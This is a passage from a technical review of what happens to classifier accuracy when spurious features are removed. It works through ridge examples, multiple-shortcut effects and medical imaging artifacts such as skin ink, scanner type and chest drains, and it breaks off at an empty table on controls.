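A one-dimensional example, derived from the ridge formula rather than taken from the paper, shows what this means for removal. The target equals a core feature x, and the spurious feature s has a correlation of 0.8 with x. Both features have variance 1. With unlimited data and a penalty equal to the variance of one feature, ridge regression gives x a weight of 0.40 and s a weight of 0.24. The table lists the mean squared errors when s still correlates with x at test time and when s is independent of x.

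| Model | s still correlated | s independent |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Retrained without s, same penalty | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Weight on s deleted | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Here x alone determines the target and data are unlimited, but removing s still lowers accuracy as long as the correlation lasts. Deleting its weight lowers accuracy more than retraining without s, as in the example with α. Without the penalty, the full model would put a weight of 1 on x and 0 on s, so removing s would not affect accuracy. A loss of accuracy after retraining may therefore mean only that the penalty, chosen while s was available, is now too strong.

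Developers usually choose the penalty that minimises test error. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, with uncorrelated core features and enough examples, this penalty lies in a range where reliance on the spurious features is positive and grows with the penalty. Tuning on test data with the same correlation as the training data therefore favours a model that uses the spurious features. They also show that when core and spurious features are independent, the error has a lower bound that rises with this reliance. The accuracy gained from spurious features, like the full model's advantage in the table, therefore depends on a correlation that may not hold after deployment.

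Bombari and Mondelli's other main result concerns random features models, which are networks with a fixed random first layer and a trained second layer. If such a network has far more units than training examples, it makes nearly the same predictions as a linear regression with a ridge penalty, even if the developer sets no penalty. The strength of this implicit penalty depends on the activation function. In a simulation, the common tanh function produced clear reliance on the spurious features, while a nearly linear function produced almost none. This makes Khani and Liang's mechanism more plausible for wide networks. But Bombari and Mondelli measure reliance without removing any features, so their theorems do not show how much accuracy would fall after removal.

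### Removing one shortcut can strengthen another

Where a dataset contains several spurious features, removing one also changes the best weights for the rest. With two of them, s₁ and s₂, the minimum-norm weight on the first is

w₁ = (θ*ᵀΠβ₁* − w₂·β₁*ᵀΠβ₂*) / (1 + β₁*ᵀΠβ₁*).

If s₁ and s₂ agree in the seen directions and both have positive weights, both contribute to the prediction, and removing s₂ increases the weight on s₁ to make up for the lost contribution. In an example from Khani and Liang, θ* = [2, 2, 2], β₁* = [1, −3, 0], β₂* = [1, 0, −3], and the training example is again [1, 0, 0]. Each spurious feature has a weight of 2/3 when the model uses both, and the weight on s₁ rises to 1 when s₂ is removed.

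For uncorrelated test features with variance 1, removing one spurious feature lowers the total error from 32 to 29. But the part of the error that comes from the second feature, which s₁ misrepresents, rises from 16 to 25. Removing both spurious features would have lowered the total to 8.

A small effect of this kind appeared in an experiment on CelebA. One network received variables for hair colour and earrings, and another received only the earrings variable. Removing hair colour lowered accuracy from 37.0 to 33.3 per cent for people who wore only earrings. It also widened the gap between overall accuracy and accuracy under the worst value of the earrings variable from 15.4 to 16.8 points.

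*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) made the problem widely known, naming it after the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. Li and colleagues argue that earlier work wrongly assumed a single shortcut per dataset. Their image set UrbanCars has two, the background and an object next to the car, and they measure how much accuracy falls when each alone is misleading. They also propose a method, Last Layer Ensemble, to reduce reliance on several shortcuts at once.

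*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) shows that, in a simple linear classifier, the gap can widen even if the model doesn't rely more on the remaining shortcut. The core feature and each shortcut contribute to the prediction with a fixed strength. Training on images with one shortcut randomised removes that shortcut's contribution but leaves the relative strength of the others unchanged. A group can then lose accuracy because the removed shortcut had favoured the right answer and outweighed a misleading shortcut.

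Suppose the core feature has a strength of 2, the background 3 and a watermark 2. If only the background is misleading, the sum is 2 − 3 + 2 = 1, and the classifier is right. Removing the watermark lowers the sum to −1, and the classifier is wrong, even though it relies on the background no more than before. In general, removing a shortcut that points to the right answer makes the classifier wrong on a group it previously got right exactly when the group's previous sum was positive but no larger than that shortcut's strength. Removing a shortcut can't lower accuracy on the group in which every shortcut is misleading, so worst-group accuracy never falls if the test includes every combination of helpful and misleading shortcuts.

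AI tools helped develop the theory and proofs in Alavi's preprint, but its experiments support the main pattern. One experiment used photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, some with a watermark added. Both the background and the watermark were correlated with the kind of bird. Randomising the background during training lowered accuracy from 97.3 to 93.5 per cent where only the watermark was misleading. Randomising the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9 to 86.2 per cent where only the background was misleading. Yet worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5 per cent to 93.4 per cent with the background randomised, 85.8 per cent with the watermark randomised, and 98.2 per cent with both randomised.

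The losses were much larger in a harder test, where a network had to tell cats from dogs in images with eight artificial shortcuts. After training that randomised four of them, accuracy fell by 42.4 points on images where only the other four were misleading. In a version with four shortcuts, even groups whose misleading shortcuts had all been randomised lost 8.5 points, which the theory had not predicted. Alavi attributes this to images where the animal was hard to recognise and the network had got the right answer from the remaining shortcuts.

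These losses are easy to overlook because developers can only test for shortcuts they know about. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) criticises the usual evaluations for confirming that a model avoids particular known shortcuts without establishing that it now uses meaningful features. If accuracy falls in a group where the removed feature was absent or harmless, a second, unidentified shortcut is one explanation to check before concluding that the core features were damaged.

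## Medical imaging artifacts that also carry clinical information

Artifacts in medical images often carry information about the patient because they don't appear at random. Dermatologists may draw on the skin around a lesion that worries them, and radiographers take portable X-ray machines to patients who are too ill to move. Removing such an artifact from a model can therefore lower accuracy even if every core feature stays intact.

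Pahde and colleagues distinguish artifacts that are irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as watermarks from a scanner, from artifacts that have a medical meaning but don't cause the outcome, such as skin markings. To work out what removal loses, it helps to divide the meaningful ones again, which gives three kinds:

- **No clinical meaning.** A bright reflection on a mole comes from the lamp or the camera.
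- **A record of judgment or condition.** A skin marking or a portable scanner reflects what a clinician suspected or how ill the patient was.
- **A record of treatment.** A chest drain is a tube that doctors insert to let air out after a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. It is in the image because someone had already made the diagnosis.

The same visible change in an image may or may not carry clinical information, depending on its cause. Pahde and colleagues artificially brightened some chest X-rays of patients with enlarged hearts, so the brightness meant nothing clinically. If a portable machine had produced the same brightness, it would have indicated that the patient couldn't get up. Software that searches a network for unusual behaviour can't distinguish these cases either, because unusual behaviour may be valid clinical reasoning that is rarely needed.

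If an artifact has no clinical meaning, removing it precisely lowers accuracy only by the amount the shortcut had inflated it. Any further loss comes from removing other information along with the artifact, as can happen when pale skin activates the model's direction for reflections. Pahde and colleagues added a black circle to skin images, a timestamp to images of the digestive tract and extra brightness to chest X-rays. With the artifact direction projected out, a ResNet50 network correctly classified 82, 83 and 72 per cent of the clean images. Fine-tuning with a penalty on that direction gave 86, 97 and 82 per cent. Since the artifacts had no medical meaning, the gaps between the two methods can't be explained by the loss of clinical information in the artifacts themselves.

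### Scanner type as evidence

Suppose a hospital X-rays 1,000 patients, 300 of them with a portable machine. In the portable group, 40 per cent have a particular disease, compared with 10 per cent of the others. With either machine, a certain finding appears in 60 per cent of patients with the disease and 20 per cent of patients without it. The finding therefore has a likelihood ratio of 3, meaning that it multiplies the odds of disease by 3. In the portable group, the odds rise from 40:60 to 120:60, a probability of 67 per cent.

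| | Portable scanner | Other scanner | Scanner type unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Prevalence of disease | 40% | 10% | 19% |
| Probability of disease with the finding | 67% | 25% | 41% |
| Probability of disease without the finding | 25% | 5% | 10% |

A model that uses scanner type should give different probabilities to two patients with the same finding if their scanners differ. If it predicts disease whenever the probability exceeds 50 per cent, it classifies 846 of the 1,000 patients correctly. Without scanner type, the predicted probability never exceeds 50 per cent, so the model classifies everyone as healthy and gets 810 right. Removing scanner type lowers accuracy by 3.6 percentage points here because the core features alone don't suffice.

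Now suppose another hospital uses portable machines for all kinds of patients, and prevalence is 19 per cent in both groups. Any patient with the finding then has a 41 per cent probability of disease. The model that uses scanner type still predicts 67 or 25 per cent, depending on the scanner, and classifies about 796 of 1,000 patients correctly. The model without scanner type still classifies 810 correctly, so removing the feature now raises accuracy by 1.4 percentage points.

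Projecting out the artifact direction while keeping the head frozen may not produce the 41 per cent. Suppose the head is linear and outputs log-odds, and the artifact direction carries only scanner type. If the reference point comes from images without the artifact, the edited model treats every patient as if they came from the group with 10 per cent prevalence. It gives a patient with the finding who was imaged on a portable scanner a probability of 25 per cent, although the true probability at the first hospital is 67 per cent. Refitting the bias would raise the 25 per cent to 41 per cent, which is the best a model without scanner type can do.

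One can also correct the output instead of the activations. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, use a formula that converts a probability r from a group with prevalence π to a different prevalence π′:

r′ = (π′/π)r / [(π′/π)r + ((1 − π′)/(1 − π))(1 − r)].

With π′ set to 19 per cent, the formula converts both the 67 per cent and the 25 per cent to 41 per cent. In reverse, it converts 41 per cent back to 67 or 25, so a hospital could take a model that does not use scanner type and adjust its predictions using the hospital's own prevalences. The reverse step requires the finding to be equally informative in both groups. If portable images were less sharp and the finding's likelihood ratio in them were only 2, the correct probability for a patient imaged on a portable scanner would be 57 per cent rather than 67.

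### Skin markings

*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested a melanoma classifier approved as a medical device in Europe. The researchers photographed 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas with and without violet surgical ink on the skin, and also cropped the marked photographs to show mainly the lesion. The counts in this table were calculated from the percentages they reported.

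| Images | Melanomas detected | Benign moles classified as melanoma | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 22 of 23 | 17 of 107 | 0.969 |
| Marked | 23 of 23 | 58 of 107 | 0.922 |
| Marked, then cropped | 23 of 23 | 3 of 107 | 0.993 |

Ink alone caused 41 more false alarms. But AUC fell by only 0.047, so the classifier still ranked most melanomas above most moles, and a higher threshold would probably have prevented many of the false alarms. That threshold would suit only marked images, though, and a clinic has both marked and unmarked ones.

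The researchers marked every lesion, so the ink in their test contained no information about which ones looked suspicious. The experiment therefore measures the harm of relying on ink when it no longer reflects a doctor's suspicion. It doesn't measure how much accuracy a model would lose if it ignored ink in a clinic where doctors mark only the worrying lesions. Cropping doesn't isolate the effect of removing ink, because it also cuts away the surrounding skin. The missing skin may be why cropped images gave better results than unmarked ones, though 23 melanomas are too few to be sure.

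The relationship between ink and diagnosis also depends on who collected the images. The researchers suspect that markings were more common among the melanomas in the classifier's training data. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images*, whose data contained no benign lesions, mentions a related theoretical risk that thick, more suspicious-looking melanomas are outlined in ink. Even descriptions of a single dataset disagree. Pahde and colleagues describe skin markings in ISIC2019 as occurring next to malignant lesions, while Bareeva and colleagues found that they occur with ordinary moles and benign keratoses. A model that learned either pattern could misclassify images from another clinic.

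### Hospital variables and hip fractures

A model can infer a patient's circumstances even when no visible object in the image indicates them. For *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) collected 23,602 hip X-rays from a New York hospital system, 3 per cent of which showed a fracture. From the pixels, their models predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.78, the type of scanner with an AUC of 1.00, and whether a doctor had ordered the image as a priority with an AUC of 0.79.

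To find out how much of that 0.78 came from the fracture itself, they built test sets that paired each image showing a fracture with a similar image without one. Matching the images on a variable makes that variable useless for telling which ones show a fracture.

| Variables matched | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|
| None (random selection) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| Age, sex, weight for height, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
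| All of these and the hospital variables | 0.52 |

When all the variables were matched, the model did no better than chance. Matching only on age and sex would not have revealed this, which matters because researchers often have only demographic variables.

The result is limited evidence about deep learning in general. Badgeley and colleagues used a network pretrained on everyday photographs, shrank the X-rays to 299 by 299 pixels and reduced each one to ten numbers, which measured it along the directions in which the images varied most. Scanner model was the best predictor of eight of those ten numbers. A fracture can appear as a thin line, which this compression may have erased. They also tested an Australian model by Gale and colleagues, which used high-resolution crops of the hip joint and was trained on twice as many images. Its AUC was 0.99 both before and after matching, although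 fewer variables were available to match on.

Whether removing spurious features lowers accuracy depends on what else the model has learned. Removing the hospital variables from the New York model would leave it almost nothing to predict with, while the Australian model apparently didn't depend on them. The New York model also wasn't a good way to use this information, because hospital variables taken directly from the records gave an AUC of 0.89, and adding the image features brought no improvement.

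### Chest drains

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a network trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the pneumothorax cases it missed had no chest drain, although 80 per cent of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had one. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one.

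An untreated pneumothorax can be fatal, but a treated one is usually harmless, so the network did worst on the patients who most needed a diagnosis. The overall score did not show this. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because the three figures are inconsistent. If the comparison images were the same throughout, the overall AUC would be the weighted average of the other two, or 0.91.

The gap also doesn't prove that the network relied on drains, since doctors may not drain small collapses, which are harder to see. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides better evidence. Its models gave higher pneumothorax scores when a drain was present, both in patients who had the condition and in patients who didn't. In patients without a pneumothorax, the size of the collapse can't explain the higher scores.

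Removing the drain feature should mainly lower accuracy on treated patients, whose diagnosis the doctors already know. Some of that loss may come from incorrect labels. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that the ChestX-ray14 labels come from radiology reports, and that some images taken after treatment still have positive labels. If the lung has already re-expanded, only the drain predicts such a label. A model that ignores the drain will correctly find no collapse, but the test will count this as an error. The paper therefore repeats its main experiment on SIIM-ACR, a dataset in which a radiologist outlined each pneumothorax.

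Kina and Petersen tested how much diagnostic information a network retains after it has learned to rely on drains. In their training data, 75 per cent of the images with a pneumothorax had a drain, compared with 25 per cent of those without. Within a balanced test set of 100 images, the network distinguished treated pneumothoraces from healthy patients without a drain with an AUC of 0.995. For untreated pneumothoraces against patients who had a drain but no pneumothorax, the AUC was 0.23, meaning the network usually ranked the patient without a pneumothorax higher.

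Recalibrating the scores separately for patients with and without drains, as if pneumothorax were equally common in both groups, changed both AUCs to 0.73. The network's internal features must therefore have retained a good deal of diagnostic information, and the 0.995 had come largely from the drains. Refitting the last layer on balanced data worked less well, reaching 0.56 compared with 0.73 for recalibration on a score that averages the two AUCs and penalises imbalance.

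Recalibration of this kind doesn't solve the problem that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found, because it normally keeps the order of the scores within each group. It can't help a network identify which of two patients without drains has a pneumothorax, which is the comparison a doctor looking for undiagnosed cases needs. Projection with a frozen head has a similar limit, since the head may still put too little weight on the core features.

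The shortcut persists with newer pretrained networks. Kina and Petersen also built a classifier on MedImageInsight, a large medical image encoder, keeping the encoder's weights frozen. On balanced test data, the classifier's probabilities were too high for patients with drains and too low for those without. Since 2019, researchers have gained several ways to correct such a model, and better evidence that the information lost from its predictions may still be inside it.

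### Proxies in a new hospital

Age, sex and race are properties of the patient rather than artifacts, but they raise the same question when a model uses them as proxies for illness. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston. They combined four diagnoses and four demographic attributes with six training methods, some of which discourage networks from using the attribute. They tested the networks on X-rays from five other datasets.

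On the Boston data, ordinary networks missed enlarged hearts about 20 percentage points more often in one age group than in another, and methods for removing the shortcut could close this gap while keeping a similar AUC. However, for recognising images with no abnormality, the networks with smaller gaps in error rates had larger gaps in calibration, meaning that the accuracy of their probabilities differed more between groups. The scanner example shows how this can happen. Giving everyone with the finding a probability of 41 per cent treats the two groups alike, but it is too low for one group and too high for the other.

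A network's fairness in Boston was a poor predictor of its fairness elsewhere. In 5 of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and attribute, networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair on the other datasets, and in 3 more the relationship was weakly positive. The amount of information a network's features contained about the attribute was a better predictor. Networks selected for having little of this information had smaller fairness gaps at the new sites on average, even though the selection used only Boston data.

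This supports removal for a model that will move between hospitals. It supports projection less, because Yang and colleagues changed how the networks were trained and considered only those whose AUC stayed close to the best ordinary network's. A model with a frozen head could lose much more AUC.

### Whether to remove the cue or record it

The argument for removing these cues is that they are unstable or circular. Ink can correlate positively with melanoma in one collection and negatively in another, and scanner type stops being informative when a hospital changes how it uses its machines. A drain is circular because it reflects what a doctor has already concluded.

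The opposing argument is that true information should be kept and given to the model openly as a recorded variable. Badgeley and colleagues found that a model with image features, patient data and hospital variables reached an AUC of 0.91, compared with 0.78 for the image alone. Yang and colleagues write that some demographic variables are direct causes of disease, such as sex for breast cancer, and that a model's reliance on them should match their true effect. Where a variable like race is only a proxy for something else, such as poverty, they leave it to whoever deploys the model to decide whether the model should rely on it.

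Both sides have reason to object to a model's hidden use of a cue. Suppose a radiologist sees the model's estimate of 67 per cent for a patient scanned on a portable machine and assumes that it reflects only the image. She knows that portable patients are more often ill, so she raises the estimate to 85 per cent, counting the same information twice as if it were independent. For a patient from the other group, the same mistake lowers the correct 25 per cent to 14. If the model had not used the cue and had given 41 per cent in both cases, her knowledge of the scanner would have led her to the correct 67 and 25, so removing the cue would have lost nothing.

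Badgeley and colleagues simulated this double counting. Combining the image model's output with patient data as if they were independent gave an AUC of 0.84, while a model trained on both together reached 0.86. With hospital variables included, the AUCs were 0.90 and 0.91. The differences are small, but AUC measures only ranking, and double counting also distorts the predicted probabilities.

Badgeley and colleagues argue that a system working without a radiologist benefits from using variables such as which scanner took the image, and that nobody needs to know it uses them. That seems right only while the system stays where it was trained. If scanner use changes, someone has to know that the model relies on the scanner before they can correct the disease prevalence it associates with each one.

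A useful test is whether the cue would be available when someone makes the decision that the model is meant to inform. Badgeley and colleagues applied a version of it by using only variables known when the image was taken, which excludes, for example, how long a radiologist later took to interpret it. The answer depends on the decision as well as the artifact:

| Artifact | Decision | Available in time? | What follows |
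|---|---|---|---|
| Skin marking | Should this patient see a dermatologist? | No, no specialist has examined the lesion | Remove it |
| Skin marking | Should the dermatologist who marked the lesion take a biopsy? | Yes, but it is the dermatologist's own opinion | Remove it, so that the model gives a separate opinion |
| Portable scanner | Which new X-rays should a radiologist read first? | Yes | Record it, and use local prevalences |
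| Chest drain | Does this patient have an undiagnosed pneumothorax? | No, the drain follows the diagnosis | Remove it, and test on patients without drains |
| Chest drain | Has the treated lung re-expanded? | Yes | Record it |

Pacemakers are an intermediate case. Pahde and colleagues note that they are more common in chest X-rays of patients with enlarged hearts than in those of healthy patients. A pacemaker is a sign of treatment, but for the heart's rhythm rather than its size. It is usually implanted before anyone checks whether the heart is enlarged, so using it to predict an enlarged heart isn't circular the way using a drain is. Whether it remains informative at another hospital depends on which patients get X-rays there.

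Even when a cue is recorded as a separate variable, the network can still detect it in the pixels. When the image reveals the scanner model almost perfectly, training can divide the scanner's effect between the recorded variable and the image features in many ways. Badgeley and colleagues hope that combined models will let doctors attribute part of a prediction to the image and part to the patient's circumstances, but in that case the division would be partly arbitrary. A clean separation requires removing the cue from the image features before adding the recorded variable, and this can still remove useful information along with the cue.

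Removing an artifact's influence also requires a record of which images contain it. Hospital image files usually store the scanner model in their headers, although Badgeley and colleagues found that the largest public datasets leave such details out. Ink and drains are less likely to be recorded. CheXpert, a large public collection of chest X-rays, has no drain labels, so Kina and Petersen trained a second network to detect drains. It reached an AUC of 0.84 on 60 images, and they discarded every X-ray for which the network's prediction was uncertain. A hospital can't exclude patients for that reason, and Delzer and Bender find that labelling images by hand is often infeasible.

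## Telling real damage from the loss of inflated test accuracy

When a test set records which samples contain the artifact, one can work out how much of a lost score was worth having. Overall accuracy is the average of the group accuracies, weighted by group size:

A = Σ p_g · a_g,

where p_g is group g's share of the test samples and a_g is the accuracy within it. Suppose the spurious feature points to the right label in 95 per cent of the samples (the majority) and to the wrong one in 5 per cent (the minority). One point of majority accuracy then counts as much as 19 points of minority accuracy. A model that relies on the shortcut gives up minority accuracy to gain majority accuracy, and on this test set the trade pays.

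| Model | Majority | Minority | Overall | Average of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 98% | 40% | 95.10% | 69.0% |
| After removal | 90% | 85% | 89.75% | 87.5% |
| Reference, trained on balanced data | 93% | 92% | 92.95% | 92.5% |

Removing the shortcut lowers overall accuracy by 5.35 points. The reference model, which had no shortcut to learn, scores 2.15 points less than the original, so that much of the drop is lost inflation. The remaining 3.2 points, the gap between the reference and the edited model, are damage. Average group accuracy rises from 69 to 87.5 per cent even though overall accuracy falls, a pattern that also appeared on CelebA when Khani and Liang withheld the earrings variable.

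The shortcut added 4.75 points to overall accuracy through the majority group and subtracted 2.6 through the minority, for a net gain of 2.15. With the same group accuracies, removing the shortcut would raise rather than lower overall accuracy on any test set with a minority share above about 15 per cent.

Calling these accuracy points inflation assumes that the correlation behind them will fail where the model is used. At the hospital where portable scanner use was associated with illness, knowing the scanner type added 3.6 points of accuracy. Comparison with a reference model trained on balanced data would count those points as inflation, even though they are correct diagnoses at that hospital.

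### How far the split depends on the reference

In the next table, the edit stays the same and only the reference model changes. The last column gives the share of the reference model's gain in average group accuracy that the edit achieves, a recovery score like the one in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024).

| Reference accuracy (majority, minority) | Inflation | Damage | Recovery score |
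|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 89% | 5.15 points | 0.20 points | 0.90 |
| 93%, 92% | 2.15 points | 3.20 points | 0.79 |
| 95%, 93% | 0.20 points | 5.15 points | 0.74 |

A difference of two or three points in the reference's majority accuracy is enough to make the same edit look almost harmless or almost entirely harmful. The recovery score changes much less, because the gain in average group accuracy is large compared with the differences between references.

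The way the reference is trained can easily produce differences of this size. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) retrained a network on Waterbirds with more weight on samples that seemed to belong to the minority groups. Worst group accuracy rose from 57.3 to 80.8 per cent, while the majority groups lost one to two points, which the paper attributes to their reduced sampling weight. In the example above, a reference that was two points too low on the majority for this reason would make 1.9 points of damage look like inflation. However, the result comes from a single run on one dataset, and the majority groups may have lost some of their accuracy because the network relied less on the shortcut.

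A network trained from scratch on balanced data can also be too strong a reference, because it may learn core features that the biased network never learned and that the removal therefore couldn't have destroyed. A closer reference keeps the biased network's early layers and refits only the head on balanced data. If such a head scored 91 and 90 per cent in the example, only 1.2 of the 3.2 points would be due to the edit, and the other 2 would be accuracy the biased network never had.

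Work on Bias in Bios usually takes a classifier trained on balanced biographies as its reference. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) calls this a non-comparable upper bound, but it is not strictly an upper bound. In the Pythia experiment by Marks and colleagues, the head refitted after ablation slightly outscored the balanced one, which would make the damage negative. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) uses the same kind of reference but also chooses which features to remove by their effect on the balanced set. Its edited classifier therefore benefits from the balanced data too, so the gap to the reference is smaller than it would be for someone without such data.

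### Absence of an artifact as a cue

Testing only on clean samples, without a reference, would be simpler, but an artifact can inflate accuracy even on samples that lack it. If band-aids occur only next to benign moles, a model can treat a missing band-aid as evidence that a mole is malignant.

A network can encode the absence of a band-aid with one unit that has a positive bias and a negative weight on whatever detects the band-aid, so the unit is active until a band-aid appears. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) say in *What is Missing?* that a unit encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the input lowers the unit's activation. They looked for such units in networks trained on ImageNet by pasting in small image patches that suppress a given channel and comparing the effect with that of random patches. In the last layer of ResNet-50, 2,036 of 2,048 channels showed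 significant suppression.

The effect on predictions is smaller. When activations were allowed only to fall, pasting in patches that suppress the most important channel changed 8.2 per cent of ResNet-50's correct predictions, compared with 3.5 per cent for random patches. Without that restriction, the figures were 84 and 8 per cent, but the pasted patches also contain evidence for other classes.

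The effect can be much larger for a spurious feature. Hesse and colleagues trained networks on 1,168 ISIC images, half of them benign, with an artificial colourful patch on every benign image and no malignant one. They tested the networks on the same validation images with different arrangements of patches. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Training | Benign, patch | Benign, no patch | Malignant, no patch | Malignant, patch |
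|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased data, no correction | 100% | 4% | 99% | 0% |
| Biased data, penalty on presence | 96% | 66% | 88% | 17% |
| Biased data, penalty on presence and absence | 91% | 74% | 88% | 43% |
| Data without the bias | not reported | 84% | 77% | not reported |

The corrections are penalties during training, not projections. The first penalises the network when its benign output depends on pixels inside the patch. The network can still lower its malignant output in response to the patch, so the second version penalises that dependence as well.

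On a test set that repeats the training bias, a correction can appear to cause collateral damage when it has only removed inflated accuracy. Every benign image in such a set has a patch, so every clean image, meaning one without a patch, is malignant. The original network gets 99 per cent of the clean images right because it classifies images as malignant whenever no patch is visible. After either correction, this accuracy would fall to 88 per cent, but a network trained without the bias gets only 77 per cent of the same images right.

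Accuracy on clean samples can also overstate how well a correction worked. With the first penalty, average accuracy on patch-free images is 77 per cent, close to the 81 per cent of the network trained without the bias. Yet the corrected network still misses 83 per cent of malignant lesions that have a patch. Heatmaps for the correct class also barely distinguish the two corrections. On the images with the training bias, 8 per cent of the attribution fell inside the patch after the first penalty and 7 per cent after the second.

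Hesse and colleagues conclude that the second penalty successfully removes the bias, because its average accuracy on patch-free images matches the unbiased network's 81 per cent. The last two columns of the table don't support so strong a conclusion, since adding a patch still lowers accuracy on malignant lesions from 88 to 43 per cent. Some of the drop may be because the patch covers part of the lesion or looks unfamiliar. Testing the unbiased network on patched images would have shown how much.

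The uncorrected network also shows that a projection can work exactly as intended and still lower test accuracy. An ideal edit would move each patched image to the point its patch-free version would occupy and leave clean images alone. Accuracy on clean images wouldn't change, but the frozen head would now classify every image as if it had no patch, so accuracy on benign images would drop from 100 to 4 per cent. Overall accuracy on the biased test set would fall by almost half, even though the edit had deleted no core feature.

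Delzer and Bender argue that projection needs no fine-tuning when the artifact occurs in only one class, because the shortcut doesn't affect predictions on artifact-free samples. This holds if the class also contains enough clean samples to keep the head from using the artifact's absence as a cue, but the training data for the network above had no clean samples of that class.

### Projection on nine small, biased datasets

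Delzer and Bender's own results, in their reproducibility study of April 2026, look far better for projection than the collapses on clean samples that Bareeva and colleagues reported. They trained a ResNet18 from random weights on each of nine dataset versions. Besides the blond hair and follicle tasks described earlier, these covered three others:

- In Squares, a synthetic dataset, the class depends on the brightness of a small red square, and the brightness of the background is spurious.
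- In Smiling, the task is to recognise smiling celebrities, and the opacity of an added watermark is spurious.
- In Camelyon17, the task is to find breast cancer metastases in tissue images, and the colour cast of the hospital that made the image is spurious.

Every dataset except the follicles comes in two versions of 1,000 images each, 800 for training and 200 for validation. The symmetric version has two minority groups of 1 per cent each. The asymmetric version has one minority group of 1 per cent and three other groups of 25, 25 and 49 per cent. Each minority group therefore has 8 training images and 2 validation images.

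On symmetric Squares, the uncorrected network reached 97.5 per cent accuracy on the validation images but an average group accuracy of 49.7 per cent. The groups contained 98, 98, 2 and 2 images, so the network misclassified one majority image and all four minority images.

The next table gives results on the test images. The column for the other three groups is calculated from the reported averages and minimums. The last column shows deep feature reweighting for comparison.

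| Dataset | Average group accuracy, before and after projection | Worst group, before and after | Mean of the other three, before and after | Average group accuracy, last layer refitted only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 → 78.6% | 1.8 → 37.3% | 67.5 → 92.4% | 52.1% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 → 85.2% | 12.0 → 63.0% | 86.8 → 92.6% | 73.9% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 → 65.9% | 7.3 → 27.6% | 66.0 → 78.7% | 57.5% |
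| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 → 65.6% | 1.0 → 14.3% | 78.9 → 82.7% | 58.2% |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 → 74.4% | 38.2 → 38.8% | 84.2 → 86.3% | 73.1% |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 → 77.1% | 40.6 → 55.8% | 88.1 → 84.2% | 76.9% |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 → 72.1% | 9.2 → 62.6% | 70.7 → 75.3% | 63.2% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 → 81.5% | 42.1 → 65.3% | 86.5 → 86.9% | 81.8% |
| Follicles | 72.5 → 76.6% | 48.1 → 66.7% | 80.6 → 79.9% | 82.7% |

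Average group accuracy rose in all nine cases. In asymmetric Blond, however, accuracy rose 15 points in the worst group and fell about 4 points in the others. If the worst group was the minority both before and after the edit, the other three groups make up 99 per cent of the training distribution. A test set drawn from that distribution would then probably have shown a fall of several points, even though average group accuracy rose slightly.

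The main difference from Bareeva and colleagues' experiments is that Delzer and Bender fine-tuned the layers after the projection, so the head could adapt to the edited activations.

Delzer and Bender also searched for the best layer, which probably helped them avoid many harmful edits. On symmetric Blond, projecting after the first layer noticeably lowered average group accuracy, and the two deepest positions also did badly. On the asymmetric version, the three deepest positions did worst. Bareeva and colleagues edited the network at the end of its convolutional layers, so they may have chosen an unfavourable position.

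The scores also measure different things. Bareeva and colleagues measured accuracy on clean samples, where a network that relied on the shortcut could still be accurate and so had much to lose. On four equally weighted groups, a network that follows only the shortcut scores 50 per cent, and so does one that gives every image the same label. The Squares network's average group accuracy would therefore have fallen by only about one point if it had collapsed to a single label. But a network with a single label gets 0 per cent in its worst group, and all nine projected networks scored higher than that, so none of them had collapsed in this way.

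The study does not show how much of the improvement comes from the projection, because it did not fine-tune the same layers for the same time without it. Deep feature reweighting is only a partial substitute for this comparison. It adjusted just the last layer, and outside the follicle data it used only 32 images from the training set. The networks already classified most of these perfectly, so there was little left to learn from them. On the follicle data, where it used 372 images, it beat projection by 6 points. Delzer and Bender also changed the selection rule, choosing the uncorrected networks by overall validation accuracy and the corrected ones by average group accuracy.

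Some of the remaining shortfall is due to selection on the validation images rather than damage. With two validation images in a minority group, one lucky answer raises the average by 12.5 points. On the follicles, the search selected a linear classifier's weights as the artifact direction and reached 76.6 per cent on the test images. The pattern direction would have reached 81.1 per cent with everything else unchanged.

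In another of their results, counterfactual knowledge distillation reached 94.5 per cent on symmetric Squares, compared with 78.6 for projection. This method adds altered training images in which only the spurious feature has changed, then fine-tunes the last layer. Since it kept the biased network's earlier layers, those layers must have contained most of what the task required. Projection's 16-point shortfall is therefore either damage or leftover reliance on the background, and we can't determine which from group accuracies alone.

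### Controls

Several further comparisons can narrow this down. The table shows what each one isolates and what it can't settle.

| Comparison | Isolates | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
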